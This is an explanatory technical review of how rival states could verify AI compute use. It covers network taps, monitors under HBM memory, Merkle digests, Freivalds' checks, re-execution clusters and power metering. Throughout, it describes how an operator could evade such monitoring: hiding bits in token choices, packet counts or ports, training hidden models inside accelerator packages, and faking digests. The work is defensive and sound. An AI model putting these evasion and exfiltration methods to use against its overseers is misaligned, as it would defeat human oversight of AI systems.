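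The more recent work relies less on the box. Cankaya thinks full protection against a highly capable attacker is unlikely soon, and perhaps ever, without people guarding the hardware. His design uses seals only as an extra layer. Cameras and guards would watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, while sensors would check for suspicious radio signals or sounds. One open problem he lists is making tamper-evident enclosures that are cheap to mass-produce and fit existing machines, because the shielded rooms that governments use for secrets are unsuitable for mass deployment. Power lines can also carry hidden signals, and the filters that block them are made in small numbers, mostly assembled by hand. How to install and power the taps securely is also unsettled.

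### Training on thousands of accelerators

Training a large model is the easier case for interception. A model with 405 billion weights has 810 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each, and the accelerators have to combine them at every step. A tap on the compute network would be very unlikely to miss that much traffic.

Taps at the edge of each pod could help even if nobody monitors the compute network, as long as physical inspection confirms that no other cables join the pods. If a gatekeeper limited a pod to the 120 megabytes a second it needs for serving customers, sending one full set of gradients would take almost two hours, while a training step normally takes seconds. This would rule out the ordinary way of training across pods, though developers might still manage it by compressing gradients or exchanging them less often.

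If the rules permit some training but limit its size, the verifier also needs to know which accelerators contributed to a model. Petrie and Aarne would have each interlock keep a running count of its own accelerator's operations and attach it to outgoing data. The recipient adds the count to its log and passes the whole log on with its own results. The counts stay separate to avoid double counting. For example, if one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends it back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they exchange.

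An operator might try to reset the operation count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an audited explanation for outside data or a long delay before the cluster accepts it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take about ten restarts and at least 30 months.

The interlock can establish where the data went more reliably than how much arithmetic each accelerator did. To measure the arithmetic, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the accelerator's own performance counters, the programs it received, or its power use. An untrustworthy accelerator could falsify its counters and not run the programs it received.

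Reinforcement learning is harder to catch because the model learns from its own attempts at a task, so much of the computation is ordinary inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes an operator that generates these attempts on the 95 per cent of its computing power under verification and calculates the updates on the other 5 per cent, in hidden data centres. The operator would have to keep bringing new weights into the monitored machines, and some of the generated text might not match the declared model when the verifier checked it. Interception makes this plan harder, but the traffic looks much less unusual than a constant exchange of gradients.

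### A job on one accelerator

Suppose the operator loads a model and a program onto one accelerator, which then spends a week searching for the answer to a single question. Taps between servers would record the files going in and a one-kilobyte answer coming out, with almost no traffic in between.

The operator can hide information in both incoming and outgoing data. Cankaya and colleagues don't limit hidden information in incoming data, because users can legitimately send almost anything. Small variations in outgoing text could carry about 0.1 hidden bits per token, even if the verifier later re-runs the model to check its replies. One accelerator serving declared chatbot customers at 2,000 tokens a second could leak the kilobyte in 40 seconds. A cluster of 200,000 could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. These are worst-case figures,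 and re-running the model bit for bit could push the leak towards zero. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies the same principle, that the more accurately a permitted computation predicts the output, the less room there is for a hidden message.

Closing that channel would still leave others. To send data, the operator could pretend a machine had failed and choose when its reply broke off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about a kilobit a day from the whole cluster, so sending the answer would take about eight days. They consider it futile to try to block every bit, and say that hidden work with very small outputs has to be caught by checking how the accelerators were used.

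One such job would be far below the scale that most proposed agreements cover. But an operator could run thousands of them at once, each on its own accelerator, with no need to communicate. This could not replace an ordinary large training run, but it could use a trained model to answer many forbidden questions.

An interlock at each accelerator would capture more than taps between servers, because it would record the program and the model as they entered. An uncompromised accelerator could then run only recorded programs, but a compromised one could already contain a hidden program or treat part of an innocuous-looking input as instructions. In either case, the interlock would record only the input. The hidden computation would generate heavy traffic between the die and the HBM, but none of these external devices can intercept that traffic.

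## Why memory inside the accelerator package cannot be tapped from outside

Ordinary server memory is much easier to intercept. It comes on small modules that plug into sockets, and its signals cross several centimetres of circuit board to reach the processor. In 2025, hardware-security researchers tapped it with cheap devices.

Socketed memory is too slow to keep an AI accelerator busy. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* compares the options. DDR, the kind in ordinary servers, is cheap and dense but lacks bandwidth. SRAM is extremely fast but stores little for its size. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the best compromise for AI work, though it costs much more than DDR. It gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection to the processor, and a connection that wide is practical only inside the package.

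### Thousands of wires under one lid

A stack of HBM has up to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, which connects them to the rest of the package. The stacks and the processor die sit on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of fine wiring that can be entirely passive. Scheffler (2026) describes a research chip whose interposer has only wiring layers and links the processor dies to the HBM stacks.

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, gives each stack of HBM4 (the generation after the HBM3E in Nvidia's Blackwell chips) 2,048 data lines that run at up to 8 gigabits a second. The bandwidth of one stack is therefore:

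2,048 lines × 8 gigabits a second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 gigabytes a second

An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, as many as 32 DDR5 server modules with 64 each. A package can have fewer connections to the outside than that. The whole assembly of Scheffler's chip fits a standard processor socket with 2,011 contacts, which have to carry power as well as signals.

To tap the memory, a device would have to reach thousands of microscopic wires, each a few millimetres long, underneath the lid and the cooling plate, without disturbing signals that engineers tuned for that short distance. A well-equipped laboratory might open one package and probe a few wires. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with logic on a chip would take tools such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire circuits at that scale. But a monitor has to leave the accelerator working for years, and a verifier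 would need thousands of monitors.

JEDEC has been preparing a variant of HBM4, called SPHBM4, that uses fewer connections and can sit on the ordinary organic base of a chip package instead of a silicon interposer. Fewer, coarser wires might be easier to probe in a laboratory, but they would still have no connector for inserting a device.

### The bandwidth gap

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a maximum memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, according to an architecture essay by manishklach. The essay also gives 1.18 terabytes a second for one Samsung stack of HBM3E at 9.2 gigabits a second per line, which works out to 1,024 data lines per stack. The B200 has eight stacks and therefore 8,192 data lines, each carrying about 7.8 gigabits a second at full bandwidth. If its host bus runs at the H100's 128 gigabytes a second, its memory bandwidth is about 62 times that of the bus, compared with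 23 times for the H100.

HBM4 widens the gap. Eight stacks at JEDEC's full rate would move 16 terabytes a second, 128 times as much as the same bus. Even if the bus were twice as fast, the memory would move 64 times as much. Manufacturers' speeds vary around the standard's 2 terabytes a second per stack. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* gives 1.64 terabytes a second for a stack of Micron's HBM4. I-Connect007's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* reports a projected 10 gigabits a second per line for Samsung's, which would be about 2.6 terabytes a second per stack.

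The obstacle is partly the limited capacity of the host bus. Even a fully cooperative accelerator could not send a monitor on that bus a live copy of all traffic between the die and the memory.

### What stays in the package

Suppose an H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM runs a language model whose weights take up 70 gigabytes. The weights cross the host bus once, when the operator loads them. To generate text, the accelerator reads essentially all of them from HBM for every token, or for every batch of tokens if it serves many users at once. At 3 terabytes a second, it can do this about 43 times a second. In a day it could read about 260 petabytes, or 3.7 million times the original load. A monitor on the host bus would record only the initial 70 gigabytes, the program, the prompts and the replies.

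A monitor outside the package would miss the activations, the intermediate results that one layer of the model passes to the next. These leave the package only if the operator has split the model over several accelerators. In training, the monitor would also miss the changing weights and the values the optimiser stores for each weight. Gradients leave the package when accelerators have to combine them, which doesn't happen in a job that runs on one accelerator.

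An operator could exploit this gap by loading a permitted model and then training it further inside the package, using text that had arrived as ordinary prompts. The new weights would not have to leave the package, because the operator could run the altered model on the same accelerator. The verifier might later find that some answers don't match the permitted model, but it might miss them if the operator kept them few and short.

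The packaging also protects the operator's model weights, which are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A spy who gets into the data centre has as much trouble reading them out of HBM as a monitor does. Encrypting all of an H100's memory traffic would be another way to protect them, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 11 per cent of the chip's 8-bit capacity. A designer who trusts the package to keep intruders out has little reason to accept that loss.

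This makes it harder to get the operator's consent, because any device that can read the memory can read the weights. The operator needs assurance about what that device can pass on.

### A monitor underneath the memory

*Guaranteeable Memory*, a 2025 workshop paper by Petrie, proposes a monitor built into the package. It would be an open-source "guarantee chiplet", a small die that shares the package with others and sits underneath the HBM stacks. Everything the processor reads or writes would pass through the chiplet, which could save snapshots of memory, record the accelerator's instructions, or recompute random samples of the declared work. It would then issue signed statements about what ran. Petrie intends these statements to hold even if the main die is untrustworthy.

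Petrie and Aarne list HBM as a possible location for their guarantee processor. They note that all leading accelerators depend on it, that few companies can make it, and that it is simpler and varies less between accelerators than most other parts. Samsung and SK Hynix have been trying to add processors to HBM so that some operations can run without the data leaving the stack. Petrie and Aarne think these processors could do the checking. But they could also do hidden work, so the verifier would have to monitor them too.

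The chiplet could not examine all the data from an HBM4 stack, but it could handle a sample of one byte in a thousand, which would be 2 gigabytes a second. Interpreting those bytes is harder because accelerators usually spread each large matrix over all their stacks to use the full bandwidth. A chiplet under one of eight stacks would see about an eighth of each matrix. To recompute a result, it would need the matching pieces from the other stacks, or a declaration of which small part of the calculation it could check alone.

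Some data also never reach HBM. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), point out that modern programs often fuse several operations into one to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention in language models, does this. Fusion does little to hinder a check on declared work, because a verifier can treat the fused operations as a single block and check its output against its input.

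An operator could try to keep all hidden work on the die. The H100's main on-die cache holds 50 megabytes, which is enough for a small model. The 70-gigabyte model in the earlier example is 1,400 times the size of the cache and would have to use the HBM constantly. An untrusted die could encrypt the data before writing them, but the chiplet could still count the bytes. If the declared work explained only half the traffic, the operator would have to account for the rest. The HBM monitor's advantage over an external tap is therefore greatest for large models, the focus of most proposed agreements.

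### Whom the verifier would have to trust

With the chiplet in place, the verifier would depend on its designers, the factory that made it, and the companies that assembled the memory stack and the package. Three companies lead the HBM market: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this concentration a liability for an international agreement, and a Chinese verifier would probably agree.

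An open design doesn't prove that the part in the package matches it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues (2026) of ways to verify chip design and manufacture, which found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. One threat in the survey was the substitution of a different die inside the package. Petrie counts the chiplet's position as protection against tampering, but it also hinders inspectors, who would probably have to destroy the packages they examined and so could check only a random sample. This loses some of the appeal of a separate monitor, which both sides could open and inspect without dismantling the operator's accelerators.

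The design work is a small part of the cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 to 40 person-years for the open-source processor block they propose for network cards. A version for memory would have less space and tighter limits on delay, because the accelerator uses HBM much more heavily than it uses the network. Manufacturers would also have to add the block to a production line, at a price that depends on how many units they sell.

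Estimates of how long this would take depend on what they include. For built-in hardware, Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer starting in late 2026 would finish the transition between 2030 and 2034. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for custom verification chips, including formal checks of the design, certification and deployment across clusters. They expect an open design to take longer because states would have to agree on it. They are arguing for a method that needs no new accelerator hardware, so a long estimate supports their case. However, Petrie and Aarne's estimate includes no obvious allowance for negotiations between rival states.

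### Custom base dies

The memory industry is already designing base dies, the chips at the bottom of memory stacks, to hold extra logic. Standard base dies do little more than move data and support testing. According to ServeTheHome, Samsung's custom version uses an advanced manufacturing process to make the base die more like a complete processor chip, while the memory dies above it remain standard. Semiconductor Engineering's *Speeding Down Memory Lane With Custom HBM* describes designs that move the memory controller into the base die, along with programmable test circuits and a high-speed link to the processor. Logic there could observe every memory request and reply.

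The commercial timetable is fairly short. In Marvell's *The Rapid Road Ahead for Custom HBM*, a Samsung vice-president expects custom HBM to be most of the market by about 2027 or 2028, and an SK Hynix manager suggests around 2029. Both companies have a commercial interest in custom HBM, and their forecasts are for memory built for speed and efficiency, not monitoring. A monitor would still have to be designed, tested and approved by both sides.

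Whether a monitoring block is affordable may depend on how many units are sold. SemiAccurate's *What Is Marvell's Custom HBM?* (2024) reports that all three major memory makers support Marvell's scheme, but warns that fixed costs will make a design unviable if it sells too few units. It suggests that Marvell, which designs data-centre chips, could offer ready-made circuit blocks for customers to combine. If one of those blocks did the monitoring, its cost could be spread over several accelerators. A die made only for machines verified under one treaty would have to recover its fixed costs from its own sales, and might sell too few units unless the treaty covered a large share of new chips.

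Customisation also undermines Petrie's argument that the guarantee chiplet should work with several makers' accelerators because they all use the same HBM standard. XPU.pub's *Marvell’s Custom HBM Upends Memory Orthodoxy* describes custom HBM as a departure from that standard. If each accelerator company specifies its own base die, designers may have to adapt the monitor to each one.

The company that designs the accelerator may also design the base die. XPU.pub expects customers to use custom HBM partly to take work off the processor, for example by processing data as it enters or leaves memory. Such a base die is part of the untrusted accelerator. A monitoring block inside it would need its own protected access to the memory lines, or the surrounding circuits could feed it a false version of the traffic. The verifier would have to check the whole base die or find a way to show that the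 rest of it couldn't interfere.

### Reading memory through the accelerator's own controller

A monitor could read existing HBM sooner by requesting its contents over PCIe, with the accelerator's own memory controller fetching the data. Petrie and Aarne suggest several places for such a device. Each NVL72 tray has eight slots for storage drives, some of which may be free. A network card can make the same requests, and perhaps a replacement for the server's management module can too. That module is easier to modify because the accelerator's speed depends less on it.

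The monitor would get only samples of the accelerator's memory, because the PCIe bus is too slow for anything more. PCIe's 128 gigabytes a second is the total for both directions, so an H100 can send out at most about 64 gigabytes a second. Copying all 80 gigabytes of its memory would take 1.25 seconds, and in that time the processor could overwrite the whole memory about 47 times. The copy would mix data from different moments unless the accelerator paused. Pausing for 1.25 seconds every hour would take up only about 0.03 per cent of the accelerator's time, so the overhead does not rule out snapshots.

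The verifier would have to trust almost everything between the monitor and the memory. In Nvidia's current scheme, driver software on the host decides which parts of memory another device may read. The operator controls the host and could leave out the part that holds a hidden model. Even if the verifier secured the software, a malicious controller could return zeros or a copy of permitted data when the monitor tries to read that part. Challenges that make the accelerator fill its memory are meant to leave no space for such a decoy.

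Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing memory readings with other evidence. If an accelerator sends an array of numbers over the network, the monitor's copy from memory should match what a network tap recorded, and the array should also appear in the receiving accelerator's memory. They leave open how much an operator could fake with false memory readings if the network records were accurate. Ideally, each additional false operation would make the forgery harder, so that one patch to the memory readings would not be enough. A job on one accelerator produces hardly any network traffic to check the readings against.

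Using an existing network card as the monitor is probably the cheapest way to see inside existing accelerators. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take two to four person-years just to find out whether these cards could be trustworthy monitors. If the integration went smoothly, their general estimate of two to four years to deploy retrofitted equipment would apply. Nvidia might also have to unblock the card's requests to the accelerator in its protected computing mode.

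### Digests instead of data

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would leave the data where they are. During training, the accelerator would compute a Merkle root for each of six arrays in every layer at every step. A Merkle root is a short digest of a large set of data that lets someone prove one entry belongs to the set without revealing the others. The operator would publish a running record of these digests. Later, the verifier would choose some entries at random, and the operator would have to prove that they match the record and follow from the declared calculation.

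Reading the arrays from HBM would slow training by 0.2 per cent, because the accelerator would use its own fast connection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the digests to slow training by 0.5 to 1.5 per cent in all. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable, which the later proof requires, would add another 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Together, these would add roughly $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, although nobody has yet produced the required kind of proof for a backward pass through a model with even a million weights.

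The method needs no new chip inside the package, but the accelerator under suspicion computes the digests. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could fabricate a consistent set of digests for a computation that never took place. They would therefore tie the digests to records from network taps, preferably taps that the verifier owns. Those taps cover traffic between servers but not traffic between neighbouring accelerators over NVLink. The digests also cover only the arrays of the declared training run, so a second model could occupy the rest of the memory without changing any digest.

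## Checking intercepted data by recomputing it

The verifier can re-run the declared program on records it chooses to check whether the program produced the recorded outputs from the recorded inputs. A recording of traffic alone doesn't show this. To be practical, re-execution has to protect the operator's secrets and use far less hardware than the original data centre.

### From traffic to evidence

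In these designs, a tap hashes the traffic in groups of network packets and sends the verifier only the hashes. This commits the operator to the data without revealing it, because nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

The verifier also needs to know when the traffic passed. In Cankaya's system overview, both sides note when each hash arrives. The tap does not write the time itself, because a compromised tap could hide information in a timestamp's last digits.

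The verifier picks some of the hashes at random only after the commitment, because an operator who knew the selection in advance could do that work honestly and fake the rest. The operator then supplies the original data, the model and the software settings to a secure facility. The facility hashes the data to check that they match the commitment, re-executes the work and compares the results. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check. A mismatch after re-execution is more ambiguous, because it could come from a false declaration or a technical fault.

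The two sides have to agree how much traffic each hash covers. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token per packet. If two prompts produce replies of 120 and 70 tokens, the first hash covers the whole first reply and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge to that hash, the operator has to submit both prompts. A single hash for a month's traffic would take a month's computation to check. Smaller groups reduce the computation needed for each check but produce more hashes to store.

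Hashing data in very small groups would also expose the operator's data. If each hash covered one token in a standard template, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

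Re-executing a training step requires the weights from the start of that step. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy takes about 810 gigabytes, so storing the copies for the last 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this modest for a large cluster. To make older steps checkable, the operator would have to keep every copy or be able to repeat the training exactly from an earlier one.

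### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction f of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random. The probability that all k are genuine is (1 − f)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, the chance that it misses every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the chance of detection is about 95 per cent.

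The total number of records does not appear in the formula. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 accelerators answer 17 billion requests a day. Checking 300 of those requests, about one in 57 million, still gives a 95 per cent chance of detection.

Rarer violations take more checks to detect. If only 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding one, which is why the earlier example used 3,200. The verifier can spread its checks over time. If it makes 300 a day, an operator that cheats at the same rate for ten days faces 3,000. The checks would almost certainly miss a single false record among billions.

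The formula counts every record equally, though records may represent very different amounts of work. An operator could put its violation into a few very large jobs, so the verifier should probably sample records in proportion to the computation they represent. The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false record and never rejects a genuine one.

Hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the rate at roughly one per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean 100 to 1,000 errors in a training run of ten million GPU-hours. A single error can look exactly like a deliberate change. The agreement may collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as cheating, but excusing them all would let a cheater blame the hardware. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations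 that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice.

### Why a small device can check a large one

Sampling lets the verifier repeat only a little of the work. For some computations, the verifier can also check an answer with much less arithmetic than it took to produce. The test for matrix multiplication is named after Freivalds, who published it in 1977.

Suppose an untrusted accelerator multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as the product. The checker picks a random vector r and computes Br, A(Br) and Cr. If C is correct, A(Br) equals Cr for every r.

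If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr is:

Dᵢ₁r₁ + Dᵢ₂r₂ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ

Once every entry of r except rⱼ is fixed, the rest of the sum is fixed too, and only one value of rⱼ can make the total zero. If each entry of r is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the test therefore misses the error at most half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof.

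A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the accelerator returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets A(Br) = (22, 50) and Cr = (22, 51), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), it gets (19, 43) both times, because the zero removes the faulty column from the calculation. Of the four possible vectors, only the two whose second entry is 1 expose the error.

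Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of missing an error to about one in a million. The checker can also do the arithmetic modulo a large prime p and choose each entry of r from p possible values. *Maverick* (2026) states that one test then misses an error with probability at most 1/p.

The test takes three matrix-vector products, each with n² multiplications, while the standard method of computing AB takes n³. For n = 4,096:

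- full product: 4,096³ ≈ 68.7 billion multiplications
- one test: 3 × 4,096² ≈ 50.3 million multiplications
- ratio: 4,096 ÷ 3 ≈ 1,365

The checker therefore does roughly 1,400 times less arithmetic, or about 68 times less if it repeats the test 20 times.

The checker still has to read all three matrices, which take up about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. An A100 at its peak 16-bit rate could finish the product in about 0.44 milliseconds. A monitor checking every such product as it happened would have to read about 230 gigabytes a second. That is more than an H100's host bus can carry, so a small monitor can check only a sample of the products.

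The accelerator must also return C before anyone outside the checker knows r. Otherwise a dishonest accelerator could work out A(Br) with little computation and make up a matrix C that passes the check. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) handles this by freezing the returned matrix before drawing the secret random vectors.

### Verifiable ASICs, Slalom and later work

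In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Riad Wahby and colleagues used checks that require little computation to verify the work of untrusted chips. (An ASIC is a chip designed for a particular task.) A government that doesn't trust foreign chipmakers may have to use an older domestic factory, which makes slower chips. The paper proposed having an advanced but untrusted chip do the work and produce a proof of each result for a slower, trusted chip to check. This is worthwhile only if the pair performs better than the trusted chip alone. The paper's design, Zebra, matched or beat the trusted chip alone for some computations with a suitably regular structure.

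*Slalom* (2018) applied Freivalds' test to neural networks. An untrusted processor computes the linear layers, and a protected area of an ordinary processor checks them. On its own, the test saves no work when a layer multiplies its weight matrix by a single vector, because the test takes about as much computation as the multiplication. One solution is to process many inputs together, so that the layer multiplies two matrices.

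Another solution relies on the weights staying fixed during inference. For a layer that computes y = xW, the checker picks a secret vector s and computes Ws once. For each new input, it only has to test whether y·s equals x·(Ws). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of about 16.8 million. The checker can reuse s as long as s stays secret, though after m uses the chance of missing an error may be up to m times as high. Training changes the weights at every step, so the checker would have to keep recomputing Ws.

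Rival states are unlikely to all trust the kind of commercial processor that Slalom uses, but a separate monitor could do the same arithmetic if it had the actual weights and inputs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes sampled proofs for language models with up to 70 billion weights, points out that an auditor with only a hash of secret weights cannot run Freivalds' test on them. The operator has to reveal the weights to the checker or use another kind of proof.

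### Rounding errors

Freivalds' test assumes exact arithmetic, but AI accelerators round almost every result, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

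Freivalds' test compares A(Br) with Cr, which are calculated by adding numbers in different orders. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that requiring an exact match would therefore reject correct products. They propose that the verifier recompute randomly chosen entries of C, adding the numbers in the same order as the accelerator. If it checks 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1 per cent of the matrix is about 10⁻²⁰.

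Recomputing about 4,600 randomly chosen entries in the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 19 million multiplications, fewer than one Freivalds test. But it has only about a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a single wrong entry, which Freivalds' test would catch at least half the time. Sampling can therefore expose an operator that skipped much of the work, but it will probably miss a small change.

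The checker could instead accept small differences. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) uses a version of Freivalds' test with a tolerance based on honest runs of the GPU. That may be enough for a customer who wants a good answer from a cloud provider. But a rival state could hide information in the tolerated differences, so the verifier has more reason to want an exact match.

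The differences are often predictable. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results, but results changed with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together. On a GPU, the largest difference was about 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit and 10⁻⁴ in 16-bit arithmetic. With one method of 8-bit arithmetic, results changed by as much as 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch.

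Cankaya would therefore require the operator to record the type of accelerator, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model between accelerators, and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. The operator would also have to avoid operations whose order depends on which part of the chip finishes first. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* exactly reproduced results from several kinds of Nvidia GPU using only a software emulator, so a verifier from a rival state may not need a copy of the accelerator it distrusts. The emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept, and Cankaya's demonstration used a model with only four billion weights.

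Exact re-execution also makes rounding errors useful as evidence. If the operator added an undeclared request to a batch and reported a smaller batch, the last digits of the other results might not match the recomputed ones. The operator could avoid this mismatch by running the undeclared request separately.

Training is harder to repeat exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for repeatable training of a model with seven billion weights on eight H100s. When the accelerators in a server split the arithmetic of each layer, however, the existing settings for repeatable communication reduce bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent. The small slowdown therefore doesn't yet apply to every large training run, though they propose new software to avoid the bandwidth loss.

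### The Secure Gateway Device

The Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside links, would collect the hashes. They designed it mainly for clusters that serve language models to customers.

The gateway overwrites parts of the packet headers because even a trivial choice there can carry a message. For example, somebody connecting to the data centre can choose a number called the source port. Choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. When the gateway changes the port, it must keep a table so that replies still reach the right place.

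Even when packets are released on a fixed schedule, an operator could hide messages in their number and order. A 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry up to 625,000 small packets in ten milliseconds. An operator could send about 19 hidden bits in each ten-millisecond period by varying the number of packets, and more by changing their order. The gateway would therefore also fix the number of packets per connection and their order. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which a chatbot's user would barely notice.

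One storage estimate is for 100,000 accelerators that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, with a separate packet and hash for every token. In a year, the verifier would collect 200 petabytes of hashes and the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data. The operator's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately high. Hashing 100 packets together would reduce the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes, and compression would reduce the operator's.

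Hashing needs little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 13 per cent of a $4,000 FPGA could hash 410 gigabits a second, which is more than the 320 gigabits a second of outgoing traffic in this example. Rewriting the packets is more complicated. Their software simulation processed only 39 megabits a second, although they cite other researchers' equipment that cleaned traffic at 100 gigabits a second.

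The design assumes that guards and sensors close every other route out of the building, and that the operator can check each hash the device sends. The estimates do not include the cost of guarding the building or rerunning the work.

### Re-execution without a jointly trusted chip

Checking the hashes requires access to the operator's data and model weights. Running the check on the verifier's computers could let the verifier steal them, while an operator using its own computers could falsify the result. Cankaya's overview proposes putting at least three small clusters inside the operator's data centre, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all receive the same data through optical splitters and re-execute the same work.

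The clusters have no other connection to the outside, and nothing leaves until their results agree. By default, the released result shows little more than which hashes passed. The operator's equipment retransmits the result to remove hidden signals, and a splitter returns a copy to the verifier's device so the device can detect any change.

A cluster powerful enough to re-execute AI work would normally contain complex chips that its own side may not fully trust. Cankaya divides each cluster into an executor, which can be an ordinary AI accelerator, and an instructor, which is a much simpler device. The instructor sends the executor the declared inputs and compares its output with the declared result. The executor never receives the declared result, because a compromised executor could then return it without doing the work.

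A processor design called TrustGuard gives some idea of how simple a checker can be. A small device called a sentry repeats the arithmetic of an untrusted processor and holds back the processor's output until the checks are complete. It checks memory cryptographically instead of duplicating the whole memory system. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that engineers might prove it correct mathematically. However, the sentry checked a general-purpose processor, which is much less powerful than an AI accelerator.

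The guarantee processor instead puts a single monitor that both sides trust beside each accelerator. This monitor could see traffic that never leaves a server and stop a forbidden job immediately, but a hidden flaw in it could mislead the verifier or expose the operator's secrets. In Cankaya's design, a flaw in the verifier's device might let some cheating through, but the device still couldn't send secrets out unless it also got past the operator's checks. But in that design the verifier learns about violations only afterwards, and neither side can be sure of getting a result, because any cluster can block it by disagreeing. A deliberate disagreement can also leak one bit of information, so the two sides would have to limit how often disagreements can happen.

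Cankaya's approach seems better suited to existing accelerators and to states that will never agree on a chip, but it assumes that each side can make its own trustworthy devices. The United States and China may be able to do that, but a state without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally. The three clusters also need to differ enough that one flaw doesn't affect them all, while still producing identical results. Nobody has yet built and attacked the complete system.

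Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could eventually replace the three clusters. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If they all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests were false. However, zkLLM proves an approximation in whole-number arithmetic instead of the accelerator's exact calculation.

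### What a matching result leaves open

Even if every result matches, the operator may also have run something else, as in the earlier example with 360,000 unexplained chip-hours. *Seal, Then Sample* similarly notes that its own proofs do not show how much physical computation took place, even when they cover every part of the model.

Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would show that the operator had no time or spare hardware for hidden work. This argument, like compute accounting, depends on knowing the accelerators' true speed. Cankaya suggests simulating how fully the declared work would occupy the chip's memory and arithmetic units, but the simulation would also need accurate specifications.

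Re-execution also does not catch an operator that claims to have run the same job more often than it did. If 1,000 customers send the same prompt and the model's settings make it always give the same reply, the operator can compute the reply once and send out 999 stored copies. Every re-execution would match, even though the accelerators did a thousandth of the declared work.

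## Energy use as a ceiling on the amount of computation

An operator that sends out stored replies leaves its accelerators free for other work, which re-execution can't reveal. But any such work uses electricity, so a power meter might limit the amount of hidden work without anyone having to read the operator's data. The argument has three premises:

- Every operation uses at least some minimum amount of energy, and the verifier knows what that minimum is.
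- All the electricity the accelerator uses passes through the verifier's meter.
- The operator cannot falsify the meter's readings.

If all three hold, the accelerator cannot have performed more operations than the measured energy divided by the minimum energy per operation.

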